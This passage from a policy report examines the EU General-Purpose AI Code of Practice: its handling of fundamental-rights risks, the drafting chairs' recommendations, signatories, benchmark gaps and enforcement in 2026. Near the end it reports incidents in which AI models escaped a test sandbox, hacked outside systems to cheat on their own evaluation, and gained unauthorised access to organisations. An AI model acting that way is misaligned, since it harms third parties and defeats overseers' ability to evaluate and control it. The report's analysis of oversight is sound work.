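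These duties make it hard for a company to hide a lenient tier from the AI Office, but they do not prevent it from adopting one. The public sees less than the AI Office, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from those summaries.

### The place of fundamental rights

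Critics disagree about how much the final list of risks improved on the third draft. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find a "fundamental rights gap" in the Code. Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk in the open search, but among the four specified risks they appear only briefly, under manipulation. ALLAI, which had campaigned for a broader list, was satisfied on this point and wrote that the final text no longer treats these risks as secondary.

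ALLAI is right that the drafters removed the separate second list, and with it the suggestion that providers could choose whether to consider discrimination. Signatories now have to consider it when they search for systemic risks. They must always assess cyber offence fully, but they have to assess discrimination fully only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk. This is less than the Act's negotiators demanded in March.

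Which risks count as systemic depends heavily on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, and the word "specific" is a good example. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. Under the narrowest, the whole category of risk must be new with the most advanced models, so almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also discriminate or help with cyberattacks. Under the broadest, the most advanced models need only have the relevant capability, even if weaker models have it too, so many more risks would qualify. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest reading but conclude that a middle one prevails, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

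Discrimination is a borderline case on the middle reading. Hacker and colleagues cite research that found training with feedback reduced some explicit biases in larger models, and other research that found implicit bias seemed to grow with model size. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. A company could use the same mixed evidence to argue the opposite. Hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods as fact, are even harder to include, because newer and larger models generally produce fewer of them.

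A signatory still cannot leave such risks out without comment. It must describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of all five types, and the search must take into account any relevant information from the AI Office. If it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has nearly all the same duties as for cyber offence, including scenarios, evaluations, external testing and an estimate of the harm. The open search therefore gives fundamental rights a place in the procedure, but a less secure one than the four specified risks have. Whether companies assess discrimination will depend largely on how strictly the AI Office reads the word "specific", and on whether it challenges reports that dismiss the risk too quickly.

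## Zacherl's public positions and the Code in use, July 2025 to December 2026

Since the Code came out, Zacherl has mostly helped other people read it. He runs an unofficial website with the full text of all three chapters. The commitments are on the front page and the measures have their own pages, whereas the Commission offers a separate PDF for each chapter. The chairs had already recommended the site in March 2025, in the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

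The site also has two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer. In a signed note, Zacherl credits these to the chairs and vice-chairs of the relevant parts, who wrote them to answer common questions from stakeholders. Any explanation of the risk assessment rules there is therefore collective work, like the rules themselves. Zacherl takes responsibility only for the site's errors and refers readers to the AI Office's documents for the authoritative version.

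The site has reached people beyond the working groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* uses Zacherl's content with permission and adds machine translations. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos referred his audience to the site's safety and security pages and called them very readable.

### The chairs' joint statement

Zacherl's views on policy are harder to find. The best evidence is a joint statement that the nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 published with the final Code. A copy appears at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Because the nine signed it as a group, it shows which positions Zacherl endorsed but not which ones he proposed. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and listed what the Commission still had to do to make the wider system work.

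They wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, so that providers could predict when the rules might change. A review would include independent experts but could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

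The European Commission now offers some guidance of this kind. Its AI Act service desk applies the chapter to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It points providers to several entries in the Code's lists of risk sources, including autonomous operation, long-term planning, access to tools and interaction with other AI systems. It also cites the rule that testers must set up a model the way people will probably use it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part of the chapter on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a checklist. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

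The chairs' most detailed request was about how many companies must follow these rules. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. Those models may come from fewer companies, since one developer can release many, but firms well behind the leading laboratories could still end up with duties designed for the leaders.

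They suggested four remedies:

- raising the threshold;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption that their model has systemic risk;
- exploring thresholds based on something other than computing power, such as capabilities;
- publishing enforcement priorities which make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

According to Campos, the chairs have publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the original one.

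The fourth remedy, which bears directly on the dispute over discrimination, is for the AI Office to apply the word "specific" fairly strictly, contrary to what the Act's negotiators had asked for. This is the closest Zacherl has come to a public position on which risks providers should have to assess, and he shares it with eight colleagues.

The chairs also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because they considered the existing legal protection too limited. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and give people the same rights as national reporting channels, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. Such a tool could matter particularly for risk assessment, because most of what the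 AI Office knows about a company's tests comes from the company's own reports, and an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a bad result is missing.

The chairs supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. The AI Office had hired good technical people, but they thought it needed many more and recruited too slowly. They held up as a model the UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own headhunters, made recruiting trips to California and paid unusually well for a government body. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both worked there when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

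The unit is still far from 100 people. It had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and about 40 by late September, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The chairs' worry about foresight came from watching the AI Office at work. Its staff had so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the frontier of AI and thinking about what it meant for the Office. The chairs proposed a separate unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. Somebody is therefore doing at least part of this work, though the presentation does not show that the Office has a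 permanent unit for it.

Finally, the chairs wanted the AI Office to be much more active internationally, because providers' reports would give it information that no other authority had. The EU has backed a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen has also promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. These are diplomatic efforts, whereas the chairs were mainly thinking of what the AI Office could contribute from supervising providers.

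### Who signed

In its opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", according to the compliance company Dastra. The opinion covered the Code's text and did not establish that any company's risk assessment was good enough. The same day, the Commission announced that 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

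Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but it has accepted the whole risk assessment procedure.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit. Article 55 does not mention independent external evaluators, for example, while the Code requires them in most cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly wrote that the chapter sets a minimum standard far above current industry practice, but it approved because this could improve safety. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 by other means.

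The European Commission's April 2026 list named 28 signatories in addition to xAI. By September there were 21. Eight small firms were no longer listed, which the Commission did not publicly explain, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The losses make little difference to the rules on systemic risk, which apply only to the most advanced models. The absence of Meta and of the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek matters more, because they make some of the most widely used models whose parameters anyone can download.

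### Whether companies can carry out the assessments

The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but companies can only run tests that exist. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues examined how well existing benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code's first appendix. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks. Hallucination accounted for the largest share. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities are central to loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks.

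This is a serious gap in the standard question sets, but testers can still assess loss of control by studying such abilities with practical tasks, and the Code accepts this kind of evidence. Because a company cannot rely on ready-made benchmarks, it has to build suitable tests or pay someone else to do so. This is much easier for a large laboratory than for a small one, as Hugging Face had warned in 2024.

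Writing down a procedure is less of an obstacle. Within five weeks of the Code's publication, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had released a sample Safety and Security Framework based mainly on the chapter. It is written as if by an imaginary developer, with example wording and gaps for a company to fill in, and anyone may use it for free. METR warned that it might not fully comply with the Code. A company can use such a template to see what to decide, but it still needs evidence for each decision.

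The Code has also been used to assess companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the testing of eight models with the Code's rules on external evaluators. Four of the models came from companies that had not signed the Code: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.6 from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

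Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI, a signatory, outlined how its safety and security work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Such an account helps compare a company's stated policy with the Code's text, but it is weak evidence that the company's assessments are rigorous, because the company chooses what to describe.

### Enforcement from August 2026

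For the first year after providers' duties took effect, the AI Office had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, conduct its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to correct a problem or take a model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

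The power to evaluate models matters most for the rules on risk assessment, because the AI Office no longer has to rely on tests that signatories chose themselves. The unit has about 40 people, so it probably cannot run its own tests often. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received a request. That figure covers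 providers of all kinds of general-purpose models, so it does not show how many have systemic-risk duties.

By then there had been two serious incidents. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

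The July attack bears on several of the choices Working Group 2 had to make. Hugging Face, which had objected in 2024 to listing loss of control, now had a concrete example in its own systems. The case also shows that a model can cheat on an evaluation and score too high for the task, rather than too low. The Code's rules on elicitation hardly address this problem, though its general requirement of internal validity does cover it. A tester who looked only at the score would also have missed the dangerous skill that the cheating revealed.

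In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her words appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Code's rules on risk assessment cover both external evaluation and monitoring after release. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later.

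Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The Code goes further, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so this promise may be of little use to the Office if the Act does not cover the test. ALLAI had warned in 2025 about the period before release.

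Politicians have criticised the response. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei, one of the negotiators who had protested against the third draft, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.
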